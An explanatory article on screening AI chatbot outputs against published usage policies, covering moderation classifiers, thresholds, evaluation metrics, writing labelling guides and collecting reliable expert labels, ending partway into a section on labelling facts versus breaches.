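# Screening AI model outputs against written usage policies with expert-labelled feedback

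## What it means to screen outputs against a written policy

Companies that run AI models publish rules on what the models may produce and what people may do with them. Screening means finding the outputs that break those rules. The written policy is the text an output has to satisfy, whether that is a usage policy, a list of forbidden content or a specification of how the model should behave. A widely used model produces far more in a day than any staff could read, so a classifier checks the outputs first. A classifier is a program that scores how likely a text or image is to belong to a forbidden category. Specialists in the policy, or in a subject such as biology, then judge a sample of outputs by hand. The company uses their judgements, called expert labels, to test and retrain the classifier and sometimes to correct the rule itself.

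Automated screening is older than chatbots. Forums and comment pages began with lists of forbidden words, which cost little and are easy to inspect, but a list can block a leaflet about breast cancer and allow a cruel remark made of ordinary words. Next came classifiers trained on labels. People mark thousands of examples as permitted or forbidden, and a program learns to tell them apart without receiving the policy itself. These classifiers kept some of the weakness of word lists. Google's guidance for developers says that its Perspective API, a free service that scores comments for toxicity, at first gave higher scores to comments that mentioned certain identity groups. Words such as "gay" and "muslim" often appear in abusive comments, and a classifier can overlearn the connection. By August 2022 OpenAI was building its classifiers on GPT language models, and *New and improved content moderation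 tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) offered developers free use of them to detect sexual, hateful, violent and self-harm content. The newest classifiers are language models that receive the policy text together with the output to be checked. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced a public version of such a classifier. The company first developed this kind for internal use and runs it alongside classifiers trained on labels.

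### One output, step by step

Suppose a user is writing a crime novel and asks a chatbot how a character would steal a coat from a department store. The chatbot writes a scene detailed enough to work as instructions.

The relevant rule might be the "illicit" category in OpenAI's current moderation service, which is free for developers. It covers advice or instruction on committing illicit acts, and OpenAI's example is "how to shoplift". The classifier returns thirteen scores between 0 and 1, one for each category. A score of 0.62 for "illicit" would measure the model's confidence that the text belongs in that category, not how much harm the text could do. A tip on petty theft can therefore easily score higher than a veiled threat.

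Somebody then has to pick a threshold, the score above which a result counts as a flag. With the same text and policy, the scene is flagged at a threshold of 0.5 but passes at 0.7. OpenAI supplies a yes-or-no verdict, but developers can set their own thresholds on the raw scores. The company warns that these thresholds may need recalibration as it upgrades the underlying model.

When an output is flagged, the developer decides whether to withhold it, send it to a human reviewer or take action against an account that keeps producing flagged material. OpenAI advises against blocking outputs automatically based on their scores, partly because a model that refuses a dangerous request and explains why can trigger a flag for discussing the danger. In the novelist's case, the developer might show the scene and queue it for review.

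A specialist reads the flagged output, preferably with the request beside it, and decides whether a fictional scene that would work as instructions counts as "advice or instruction", which the one-line category does not settle. If the specialist decides that the scene is permitted, the flag was a false positive, and the company can add the scene to the training data as an example of what not to flag. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a similar loop that combines real-world data stripped of identifying details, expert annotation, synthetic examples written to fill gaps, and active learning (choosing for labelling the examples likely to teach the classifier most). *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs* (Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes an interface built at IBM in which people probe a model and tag the harms that IBM's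 small classifiers got wrong. The corrections went into a database, but using them to improve the classifiers was still only planned when the paper appeared.

If three specialists read the scene and split two to one on whether it breaks the rule, more training data will not help much, because the problem is the rule's wording. Somebody has to clarify what the rule means for fiction.

### Rules on use, rules on content, specifications of behaviour

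Whether the shoplifting scene breaks the policy also depends on the kind of policy. AI companies publish three kinds, and each requires different evidence.

Usage rules govern what people do, so an output alone may not show whether someone has broken one. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective November 20, forbid using its services for fraud, harassment or academic dishonesty, among other things. A pupil could request an essay on *Hamlet* to hand in, and a teacher could request the same essay as a model answer, so a reviewer can't detect the dishonesty from the text. Rules often specify the user's purpose. Of the five rules on misleading activity in Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), four apply only where the user acts "in order to deceive". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans searching for weaknesses in a computer system without the owner's authorization,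 but the same code could come from an attacker or from a tester under contract.

The conversation sometimes reveals the user's purpose, but some rules can't be checked even with the whole conversation. Anthropic requires that a qualified person review medical or legal recommendations before they reach someone who might rely on them, and that the recipient be told AI was involved. Any such review or disclosure would happen after the output has left the system. Checking compliance with Anthropic's ban on coordinating malicious activity across several accounts requires looking at all the accounts.

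Content rules apply to the output itself. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* list material that its chatbot should not generate, such as pornography, instructions for self-harm and gratuitous gore. Axios' *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot* (2024) dates their release to July of that year, after Google's AI summaries had included advice to eat rocks and put glue on pizza. A reviewer can apply most of these rules from the output alone. However, Google takes educational, documentary, artistic and scientific applications into account, and a reviewer who sees a paragraph without its conversation may not be able to tell that it belongs to a lesson. The guidelines also cover factual errors that could do serious harm. To spot these, the reviewer needs some medical knowledge but may not need to know anything about the user.

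A specification of behaviour sets out how a model should respond to a request, including when it should help. OpenAI reorganized its specification, the Model Spec, around five values in October 2026, as described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. An earlier OpenAI account, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), includes the case of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. An answer that opens with ethical questions breaks the specification, though a content classifier would not flag it. OpenAI also has a default against abusive language, but a user who asks for a roast should generally get one, so whether a paragraph of insults complies can depend on a request made much earlier in the exchange. Google's *Our approach to the Gemini app* works the same way. The model should write a letter in favour of lower taxes if asked for one, but present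 several views if asked which Dakota is the better state.

To judge an output against a specification, a reviewer needs the conversation, including any developer instructions that the user never saw. Even then, the user's intent is mostly hidden. OpenAI concedes that its model can rely only on what is observable in the current interaction, and rarely knows what the user intends or will do with the answer. A classifier working from the same transcript has no more information. Examples in a specification can help with doubtful cases if the examples are also doubtful cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so they do not help the reader with difficult cases.

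Real policies mix rules about use with rules about content. OpenAI merged its separate use-case and content policies into one in February 2023. Anthropic's policy is nearly all about use, but it contains a plain ban on sexually explicit content, which a reviewer can usually apply by reading the text alone. The automatic screen also doesn't follow the published policy line by line. Anthropic tells users that a block does not by itself indicate a violation, so the number of blocks doesn't measure how often people break the policy.

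### Prompts and outputs, before and after display

Companies also screen requests, such as the novelist's. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service runs both the prompt and the completion through a set of classifiers. According to Google, input filters often target attempts to trick the model into breaking policy, while output filters catch harmful text that the model produces unintentionally.

A prompt and its output can get opposite results. If a user requests a weapon design and the model refuses, the prompt is bad but the output is acceptable. If a user asks about a smell of gas and the model recommends using a lit match to find the leak (the match is an example from Achintalwar and colleagues), the prompt is fine but the output is dangerous. A rule about content applies only to the output, and the prompt serves as evidence of context. A classifier that works on one type of text may also do badly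 on another. The IBM group had trained its classifiers mostly on short utterances, and found that they performed poorly on long model outputs and on intricate, evasive answers.

Developers also have to choose when to check the output. Blocking works only if the check finishes before the user reads the text, but chatbots usually display words as they generate them. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two ways to handle this. By default, the service holds the output back, checks it in chunks and releases each chunk that passes. Developers who want more speed can display the text immediately while the filter runs alongside. The warning then arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage, so the user may already have read it, and the developer's application has to remove it from the screen. OpenAI's moderation service returns scores for a streamed response only when the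 full output is ready, so a developer who wants to block has to wait until then to display the text.

A slower, more careful classifier makes the problem worse. In biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses a small, fast classifier, tuned to miss little, to find outputs that touch on the subject, and sends only those to the classifier that reads the policy. The company checks outputs from its video generator, Sora 2, step by step and blocks violations in real time. In some other cases, it runs the check in the background during the conversation and intervenes if it finds a violation.

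Reviewing an output after delivery cannot stop the first reader from seeing it, but the review can draw on more evidence, which suits rules about how outputs are used. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* page describes a mix of automated systems and human review, followed by a notice to the user, possible restrictions for repeated violations, and an appeal. Microsoft also monitors for behaviour that suggests a breach of its terms, separately from its content filter. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering annotations*, developers can set the filter to label an output's category and severity without blocking it, so they can see what a stricter setting would have caught before they impose it.

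### Measuring a classifier on 100 outputs

How good is the screen? Suppose an expert labels 100 outputs and the classifier, at some threshold, flags 25 of them.

| | Expert: breaks the rule | Expert: permitted | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier flags it | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Classifier lets it pass | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged outputs that break the rule (15 of 25, or 60%). *Recall* is the share of rule-breaking outputs that the classifier flags (15 of 20, or 75%). The *false positive rate* is the share of permitted outputs that it flags (10 of 80, or 12.5%). People easily confuse this rate with the share of flags that are wrong, which is 10 of 25, or 40%.

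The *F1 score* folds precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A classifier that flagged all 100 outputs would have perfect recall but only 20% precision, and its F1 would be 0.33. F1 doesn't show which kind of mistake a classifier makes. If a higher threshold makes the classifier flag just 12 outputs, 11 of them correctly, precision rises to 92% and recall falls to 55%. F1 hardly moves, at 0.69, but the screen now misses nine violations instead of five. That change is bad for a rule about bomb-making but might be good for one about mild profanity.

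The *base rate* is the true share of rule-breaking outputs in the traffic. The 20% in the table is an estimate of it only if the 100 outputs were drawn at random. Violations are usually much rarer in real traffic, and precision falls with the base rate even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same. Reviewers who look only at flagged outputs can calculate precision but not recall, because they never fill in the second row of the table, which counts the unflagged outputs.

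All these figures except the base rate are calculated at a single threshold. The area under the precision-recall curve, or *AUPRC*, summarizes a classifier's performance across all thresholds. A perfect classifier has an AUPRC of 1, while one that assigns scores at random has an AUPRC of roughly the base rate. An AUPRC of 0.75 is therefore impressive if 2% of the test examples break the rule, but much less so if half of them do. OpenAI reported 0.950 for sexual content, 0.747 for illicit advice and 0.637 for threatening harassment, measured on text, when it released the model in September 2024. These differences may partly reflect how common each category is in the test data.

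Every one of these measures takes the expert's column as the truth, and experts disagree with each other. *Kappa* measures their agreement after subtracting what chance alone would produce. Put a second expert in the classifier's place in the table, with the same numbers. The two agree on 15 violations and 70 permitted outputs, so on 85% of cases. But the first expert marks 20% of outputs as violations and the second 25%, and two people labelling at random at those rates would agree on 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 65% of cases anyway. Kappa is the part of the remaining distance that they cover:

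kappa = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57

Correcting for chance agreement can lower the score sharply. If one expert flags 20 of 100 outputs and a second passes them all, they agree on 80, but their Cohen's kappa is zero. Cohen's kappa compares two labellers, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more.

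## Turning a policy into rules that can be labelled

OpenAI's usage policies, effective November 20, 2026, bar customers from building or offering AI tools that give other people "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Specialists who had only that clause to work from would soon disagree about real outputs. One might count an answer about a user's blood pressure tablets as tailored advice, while another might count it as general information. Neither could tell whether it requires a licence without knowing where the user lives.

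The October 2025 version of this clause, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" and gave law and medicine as examples, but didn't specify who must not provide it. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*, many users wrongly concluded that ChatGPT would stop answering medical and legal questions. The current clause covers people who make tools for others, so it doesn't apply to someone asking about their own rash. OpenAI's changelog doesn't list the rewording, so a team that labels outputs should record which version of the policy its labels apply to.

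### From a clause to a labelling guide

A labelling guide is the detailed version of a policy, with definitions, exceptions and examples, that labellers apply. To write one for this clause, a team first sets aside what an output can't show, which here is the professional's involvement and whether the customer offers a tool to other people. Labellers then decide only whether the output contains licensed advice, the kind the clause covers. If it does, the team has a reason to look at the customer's product but has not yet established a violation. The clause also forbids customers to state or imply that the AI itself holds professional credentials. This is much easier to label because the violation can be visible in the output, as when a chatbot introduces itself as a qualified solicitor.

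The next step is to define the terms, and Anthropic's usage policy that took effect on November 12, 2026 has some definitions worth borrowing. Most of its changes clarify existing rules, including the requirements for health and finance, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). Medical recommendations now include any diagnosis, any recommendation or change of treatment, including doses, and any reading of a person's symptoms or test results that leads to a diagnosis or treatment plan. The legal category covers advising individuals on their rights, obligations or liability, telling them what to do in a specific matter, and preparing documents for them to sign or file.

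With these lists, the team can define "tailored" as applying medical or legal knowledge to facts about a particular person. "Advice" can mean a conclusion about that person's condition or legal position, or a recommended step. "Requires a license" is harder to define because it depends on local law, and the labeller rarely knows where the user is. It is more practical to replace this phrase with the two lists, which makes the labels more consistent. However, labellers will then flag some help that anybody may lawfully give, such as filling in a simple form, and miss licensed professions on neither list, such as structural engineering.

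The exceptions come from the same source. Anthropic excludes general information, wellness content on subjects such as sleep and exercise, internal drafting and research, and help with understanding a diagnosis or decision that a qualified person has already given. If that help adds a new recommendation, however, it counts as advice. Labellers will see many borderline outputs, so the guide needs worked examples of them. The examples below are invented.

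| Situation | Output | Licensed advice? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks how ibuprofen affects blood pressure | Explains that it can raise it | No | General information |
| A user on blood pressure tablets feels dizzy | Recommends halving the dose until the next appointment | Yes | Changes a dose |
| The same user | Mentions that dizziness can be a side effect and urges a call to the doctor today | No | Refers the user to a professional, though this comes close to triage |
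| A user wants a hospital letter in plain English | Restates the letter, then adds that the second scan looks unnecessary | Yes | The added sentence is new advice |
| A tenant complains of a broken boiler | Drafts a polite letter requesting a repair | No | Takes no position on the tenant's rights |
| The same tenant | Declares the lease broken and recommends withholding rent | Yes | Advises on a specific legal matter |

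The call to the doctor and the letter about the boiler could have been decided the other way. Anthropic's definition includes interpreting symptoms for triage, so a strict reader would flag the advice to ring today. Either decision can work for the labels, as long as somebody makes it and writes it down before the labellers meet such cases.

The team also has to decide how much of the conversation labellers see. Whether advice is tailored usually depends on what the user revealed earlier, so for this clause labellers need the user's messages as well as the output. They also need a rule for claims that nobody can check. If they accept a user's statement that she is a nurse, anyone can get around the clause by claiming to be one, but if they ignore it, they will flag a good deal of ordinary hospital work. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) accepted some wrong flags of this sort in *A Holistic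 Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. Their taxonomy counts "I will kill you" as violence, though they note that it may be harmless in fiction. The classifier should receive the same context as the labellers, because otherwise part of its measured error will come from missing information.

### Why levels reduce disagreement

A yes-or-no label often makes people judge both what an output contains and whether that is bad enough to forbid. Two labellers can agree on what a contraception leaflet says but label it differently for "sexual content", one choosing "yes" because it is about sex and the other "no" because it is harmless.

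The taxonomy behind OpenAI's 2022 moderation service, which Markov and colleagues describe, separates the two questions by grading content. Sexual content involving minors is S3, sexual activity that could be illegal in real life is S2, and other erotic content is S1. Medical and educational material is S0, which the policy permits. In the hate category, threats and calls for violence are H2 and derogatory stereotypes are H1. Neutral mentions of a group (H0.a) and hateful speech quoted for commentary (H0.b) are permitted. Violence has three levels, and the lowest is permitted. Self-harm and harassment have no levels.

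Much of the benefit comes from the permitted levels. A labeller can put the contraception leaflet in S0 without pretending that it isn't about sex. Markov and colleagues report that subcategories can greatly reduce disagreement and the number of hard cases, though they base this on practical experience rather than an experiment.

Levels also add boundaries that people can disagree about. The line between S1 and S2 depends on what is illegal, for which the team mostly followed US law. The policy treats both levels as undesired, so disagreement over whether something is S1 or S2 doesn't change the verdict, but disagreement over whether it is S0 or S1 does. With graded labels, a team can see which boundaries people disagree about and focus on those that affect verdicts.

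The advice clause could have levels too. Level 0 would be general information and explanations of advice already given. Level 1 would be an interpretation of a person's situation without a recommendation, such as a conclusion that their symptoms fit a migraine. Level 2 would be a recommendation to do something, such as taking a new dose or withholding rent. If the company later decided to permit level 1, it could work out the new verdicts from its existing labels.

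### The golden-set cycle

However carefully a team writes its guide, it won't foresee every unclear case. Markov and colleagues found theirs in regular calibration sessions, where they went over ambiguous examples and cases on which outside labellers and OpenAI's own auditors disagreed. They then added definitions and examples to the instructions. In August 2023, OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) set out a faster method, in which a language model plays the part of a new labeller:

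1. Policy experts choose a small number of examples and label them according to the policy. This is the golden set.
2. GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers.
3. The experts study the differences, ask GPT-4 for the reasoning behind its labels, and rewrite whatever was ambiguous.

The second and third steps repeat until the experts are satisfied with the text.

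Suppose the experts label 50 outputs for the advice clause and the model's labels differ from theirs on eight. In five, the model flagged a plain-English version of a hospital letter because the draft guide counts interpreting test results as advice. The experts had all let these pass because a doctor had already explained the results to the patient. They had never written that exception down, so they add it to the guide and run the model again. Three differences remain. In two, the guide is clear and the model misapplied it. In the third, the experts check their own label and find it was wrong.

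Only the hospital letters revealed a fault in the policy text. Asking the model for its reasons helps the experts sort the differences, but they need to treat its explanations with some caution because these may not describe what produced the labels. Agreement can also be misleading, because a model trained on a great deal of human writing has absorbed many of the experts' assumptions and may use them to reach the same verdict even where the text is vague.

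OpenAI said the method cut the time to develop and customize a policy from months to hours. Developers could also use GPT-4's labels to train a much smaller model to handle large volumes of content. The company did not set a level of agreement at which to stop.

Two years later, OpenAI recommended a version of the cycle to users of its public classifier. Its *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) advises teams to run a new or revised policy through the model before adopting it, to check for overly broad definitions, unclear examples and borderline cases. Teams can also compare alternative definitions on live traffic, because changing the wording requires no retraining. Meanwhile, Dave Willner, who had led trust and safety at OpenAI, helped develop a method that can start without a golden set.

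### Binocular Labeling

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (*CoPE*, 2025) needed unusually clear policies because they trained a small policy-reading classifier on sets of rules written to contradict one another. Samidh Chakrabarti and Willner founded Zentropi, which sells the system, so they have a commercial interest in the results, although the model is free to download.

The Binocular Labeling method relies on the idea that if a rule is clear, a faithful paraphrase of it should lead to the same verdicts. If an output's verdict changes with the phrasing, the rule is probably unclear about that output.

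The team wrote a policy by hand and asked a language model, Claude 3 Opus, to change the wording as much as possible while preserving the meaning. They lightly corrected the paraphrase, then used SafetyKit, a moderation tool built on GPT-4, to label a collection of unlabelled texts twice, once under each wording. They read only the texts whose two labels differed, and for each one a person decided which label was more faithful to the original policy. The team used these mismatches and SafetyKit's explanations to work out what to clarify. They revised the policy, had it paraphrased again, and repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 score above 0.9.

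For the advice clause, the guide might count "adjusting a medication" as advice, and the paraphrase might read "changing how somebody takes a medicine". An output that suggests taking a tablet in the evening instead of the morning could easily pass under the original and fail under the paraphrase. The reviewer would then notice that the guide is unclear about whether a change in timing counts as advice. A golden set reveals this gap only if an expert happened to include such an example.

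An F1 score of 0.9 still leaves plenty of mismatches. Suppose the original wording flags 100 of 1,000 outputs and the paraphrase flags 110, with 95 flagged under both. Then

F1 = 2 × 95 / (100 + 110) ≈ 0.90

and 20 outputs have verdicts that depend on the phrasing, roughly one for every five on which the labellings agree that there is a violation. Chakrabarti and colleagues had people go through remaining discrepancies by hand before they settled the final labels.

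Some mismatches aren't caused by unclear rules. The paraphrase may have shifted the meaning slightly, or the model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Labelling the outputs twice with identical wording would show how often answers vary between runs. A more serious weakness is that if the model misreads both wordings and reaches the same wrong verdict, the method misses the error, because nobody reviews outputs whose verdicts match.

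The stopping rule for revisions is also weaker than the standard it stands in for. Chakrabarti and colleagues define a clear policy as one that lets independent readers reach the same conclusions, and they set the bar at an F1 of 0.9 between human labellers. Their stopping rule compares two labellings by the same machine, so a policy could pass even if doctors disagreed about how to apply it.

They also made the task easier by choosing policies that were all in English and left out anything that would require a reader to check a claim or guess an author's intentions. The policies covered seven areas, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales, but not professional advice. The method would probably work for the narrow question about what an output contains, but not for OpenAI's full clause, which depends on a professional the reader cannot see.

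### Writing for a classifier that reads the policy

Once the rules are clear, the team has to write them in a form that a policy-reading classifier can follow. Most published advice on this comes from practitioners who tried different versions and reported what worked, without publishing the comparisons.

OpenAI recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens for gpt-oss-safeguard, or very roughly 300 to 450 English words (a token is a word or a piece of one). It bases this on early testing but gives no figures, and says the model can still produce reasonable results with policies of about 10,000 tokens. A policy that is too short gives the model too little detail, and one that is too long may confuse it. Putting several policies into one prompt causes "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy". A company with a long policy should therefore compress each category to between 300 and 600 tokens,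 including one or two examples of content that breaks the rule and one or two of content that doesn't.

The full labelling guide for the advice clause, including its table, would probably exceed that. A team may therefore keep a long guide for people and a short one for the classifier. It then has to check that both lead to the same verdicts. Otherwise, it will be using the human labels to test the classifier on a rule the classifier never received.

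OpenAI's recommended format has four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what violates the policy and what doesn't, and four to six short examples close to the boundary. The instructions should specify exactly what the model must return, and appear near the top and again before the examples. OpenAI advises avoiding words like "generally" and "usually" and providing a way to send ambiguous cases to human review. The text should also specify which rule takes precedence when two apply. For example, an output that recommends a dangerous dose to somebody who wants to hurt themselves falls under both the advice clause and the self-harm rule, but a classifier may have to choose one label.

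Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) gave similar advice in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, before they built CoPE. They recommend using headings, lists and bold type for defined terms, and building complicated definitions out of simple ones. They warn that if a hate speech policy doesn't list the protected groups, a model may overlook gender or treat hobbyists as a protected group. They also favour many small categories over a few broad ones, because broad categories make it hard to find the cause of a model's errors.

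Their most distinctive advice is about the order of categories. They compare a policy to a series of sieves, so a text that fits an early category never reaches the later ones. Common categories should come first, which often means starting with what is permitted. Categories that are especially important to get right should move up, and special cases should come before general ones, so sexual content involving children comes before sexual content. Within a category, they put exclusions before inclusions. OpenAI's template, by contrast, lists violations first, although the sample spam policy in the same guide opens with allowed content. Neither source reports testing one order against the other, but a team can do so on its own labelled examples in an afternoon.

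Some of the 2024 advice may be out of date. Willner and Chakrabarti told the model to think step by step, but gpt-oss-safeguard already reasons before it answers, and OpenAI asks only for a short justification. Willner and Chakrabarti also admit that such policies are burdensome to maintain and repetitive enough to be hard for people to read, which is still true. For example, in their own sample policy, the last item under the heading for what hate crime text includes describes something that is *not* hate crime text.

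### Revising from errors, and fitting the text to the golden set

If a language model can find the unclear passages, it might also be able to repair them. The most detailed recent experiments come from biomedical research, where the task is to mark disease names in scientific abstracts. This task differs from screening outputs but relies on the same kind of written guide. In *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the guidelines that human experts had used to label a well-known collection of abstracts, and compared its labels with the experts' on five documents at a time. A model then analysed the errors and revised the guidelines. In another version of the experiment, a human expert revised them using the model's report.

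GPT-4o reached an F1 score of 0.36 without guidelines, where an answer counted as correct only if it had exactly the right words and the right category. The table gives its scores with the guidelines.

| | Original guidelines | Revised by a model | Revised by a human expert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All disease names | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Specific diseases | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Classes of disease | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
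| Disease names that modify another noun | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Phrases that name several diseases | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

The overall score rose with each kind of revision, but the score for phrases that name several diseases fell sharply. A team that tracked only the overall score would have adopted the expert's version without noticing this drop. The expert's version outscored the model's only because it was better at sorting names into the right categories. When Kim and colleagues ignored the categories, the model's revision scored slightly higher than the expert's, at 0.73 against 0.71.

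Some errors came from conventions that a reader would struggle to guess. GPT-4o often skipped the word "tumor", which can refer to a physical mass rather than a disease. The medical vocabulary behind the collection treats "tumor" and "cancer" as synonyms, so the human experts marked both.

Every such revision may fit little beyond the examples that prompted it. In the advice clause, a team that sees the model flag a plain-English hospital letter might add an exception for hospital letters. The model's label would then match the experts' on that example, but the model would still flag plain-English versions of blood test reports. After several rounds, the guide has an exception for almost everything in the golden set, so agreement with the experts is high on that set even if the model still mislabels similar texts outside it.

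The remedy is to have experts label a second batch of examples at the start and keep it from everyone who edits the policy. Suppose that after the final revision the model agrees with the experts on 48 of 50 golden examples (96%) but on only 156 of 200 held-out ones (78%). Chance is unlikely to produce a gap that large, which means much of the apparent improvement came from exceptions tailored to the golden examples. The three steps OpenAI published in 2023 do not include this check.

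Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, revised guidelines on 10 documents and measured the results on 100 others, using models from the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families. In each round, a model compared the most frequent kind of error with cases it had labelled correctly, then wrote one general rule with an explicit exception. It was instructed to avoid rules tied to particular words and changes that would cause errors on the correct cases. The procedure discarded any revision that did not improve agreement on the 10 documents. A rule that fits only those 10 could still pass this check, so the separate test on the other 100 matters. Kim and colleagues conclude that guidelines can improve with this little supervision, but that the method leaves substantial room for improvement.

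A held-out batch is a useful test only until the experts use the model's errors on it to revise the guide. It then becomes part of the golden set, and the next revision needs a new batch. The examples printed in the policy must stay out of the test for the same reason. Even a new batch shows only how well one model reproduces the verdicts of the experts who wrote the guide. To find out whether other people can apply the guide, the team has to give it to specialists who did not help write it and compare their labels.

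## Getting reliable labels from experts

The knowledge needed to apply the rule determines which specialists should test the guide. For example, anyone who knows the policy can see that the output recommending halving a dose of blood pressure tablets changes a treatment, but a clinician is needed to judge how dangerous the change is.

### Choosing experts for each rule

Policy staff know what the company meant by a rule, so they should settle its exceptions and borderline cases. They usually can't tell whether a medical answer is safe. A clinician can, though a cardiologist may know little about suicide risk. A lawyer can recognize when a letter takes a position on a tenant's rights, but only under laws they know. Whether an answer breaks a weapons rule often depends on whether the instructions would work. A layperson may flag a lurid passage that is useless to an attacker and miss a dull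 one that supplies a step the attacker was missing.

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes Pinterest's hierarchy of labellers. Policy experts write the rules and have the final say on what they mean. Highly trained specialists label the golden set. Experienced reviewers supervise the large human teams, which do most of the labelling together with language models. Labels from the lower levels are cheaper but less trustworthy.

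Qualified experts can still disagree. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot answers to invented mental health messages. The psychiatrists shared a rubric and had calibrated their use of it, but their intraclass correlation was only 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the factor they were rating. This statistic measures agreement on numerical ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most on the topics where mistakes matter most, suicide and self-harm.

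Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology reached better agreement on narrower questions. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) had them label 94 cases under four rules, one of which requires a recognized crisis resource when the user is in crisis. Their kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.88, depending on the rule. The trainees belonged to the research team and had helped define the rules, so outsiders would probably agree less. Still, the contrast suggests that a team may gain more by asking narrower questions than by hiring more senior experts.

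Trained non-experts are enough when the guide answers the question and the evidence is visible in the text. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) split 60 people into three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Agreement (kappa) was 0.78 in the group with detailed guidelines, 0.15 in the group with only a short definition, and 0.20 in the group that gave their personal opinions.

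People can also agree on a wrong answer, so someone has to compare their labels with an expert's. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, did this for German TikTok comments that might be hostile to immigrants. A domain expert relabelled 120 comments without seeing the crowd workers' labels, and agreed with the majority label on 88.3% of them and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. For a rule against this kind of hostility, a company could accept unanimous labels and send split ones to the expert. It could not do the same for a rule about drug doses, because laypeople might unanimously approve a lethal dose.

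Language models can replace some of the non-experts too. Hakimi and colleagues paid $416 for 5,000 human labels and $28 for about 26,000 from GPT-5.2. They trained small classifiers on each set, and the GPT-5.2 labels produced the better classifier with three of the four underlying models. However, the classifiers trained on GPT-5.2 labels were more confident when they were wrong, so a company that sends only low-confidence results to reviewers would catch fewer of these classifiers' mistakes. The researchers still needed human labels to determine which classifier was better.

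### What to ask the expert for

An expert can give just a verdict on an output or much more detailed feedback. The table shows what a doctor might say about the advice to halve the dose, using the levels from the advice clause.

| Form of feedback | The doctor's response | Use in retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Breaks the rule | Trains and tests any classifier |
| Severity | Level 2, a recommendation to act | Lets the company move the line later, or penalize serious misses more heavily |
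| Clause breached | Changes a dose | Shows which part of the policy the classifier is learning badly |
| Written reason | The dizziness could have another cause, and a sudden cut could be risky | Exposes gaps in the guide and supplies examples for a policy-reading classifier |
| Corrected answer | The same reply, but with advice to ring the surgery today | Gives the classifier a permitted text that closely resembles the violation, and can train the chatbot itself |

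A yes-or-no verdict is the quickest label to collect, but it doesn't show how serious a problem is. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians could rate aspects of a chatbot's behaviour as best practice, suboptimal with low potential for harm, highly likely to cause harm, or not relevant. "Suboptimal" was the most common rating, at 33.6% of 1,350 ratings. With a yes-or-no label, the clinicians would have had to mark that behaviour as either acceptable or prohibited.

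Exact severity is harder to agree on. The two trainees in the study by Lyu and colleagues chose the same level in 59 of 94 cases, but were within one level of each other in 89. Training on such labels should therefore penalize a classifier less for missing by one level than by three.

Asking labellers which part of a rule an output breaks can improve their verdict on whether it breaks the rule. When Hakimi and colleagues asked pilot labellers a single question about hostility to immigrants, agreement measured by kappa was only 0.175. They then asked separately whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. Agreement rose to 0.49 on a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha. The separate answers also showed that labellers agreed more about the subject of a comment than about its hostility.

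Written reasons take the most time, and they may not be the real ones. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological research showing that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Corrected answers should change as little as possible, because if the doctor's rewrite is also shorter and kinder than the original, the classifier may learn to recognize kindness. A sensible compromise is to collect the verdict and the clause for every output, and ask for reasons and corrections only where labellers disagree or the classifier failed.

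### Labelling a fact and labelling a breach

You can ask labellers directly whether an output breaks a rule, or ask them whether each thing the rule forbids is present and let a program work out whether the rule is broken. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that the two methods give different answers.

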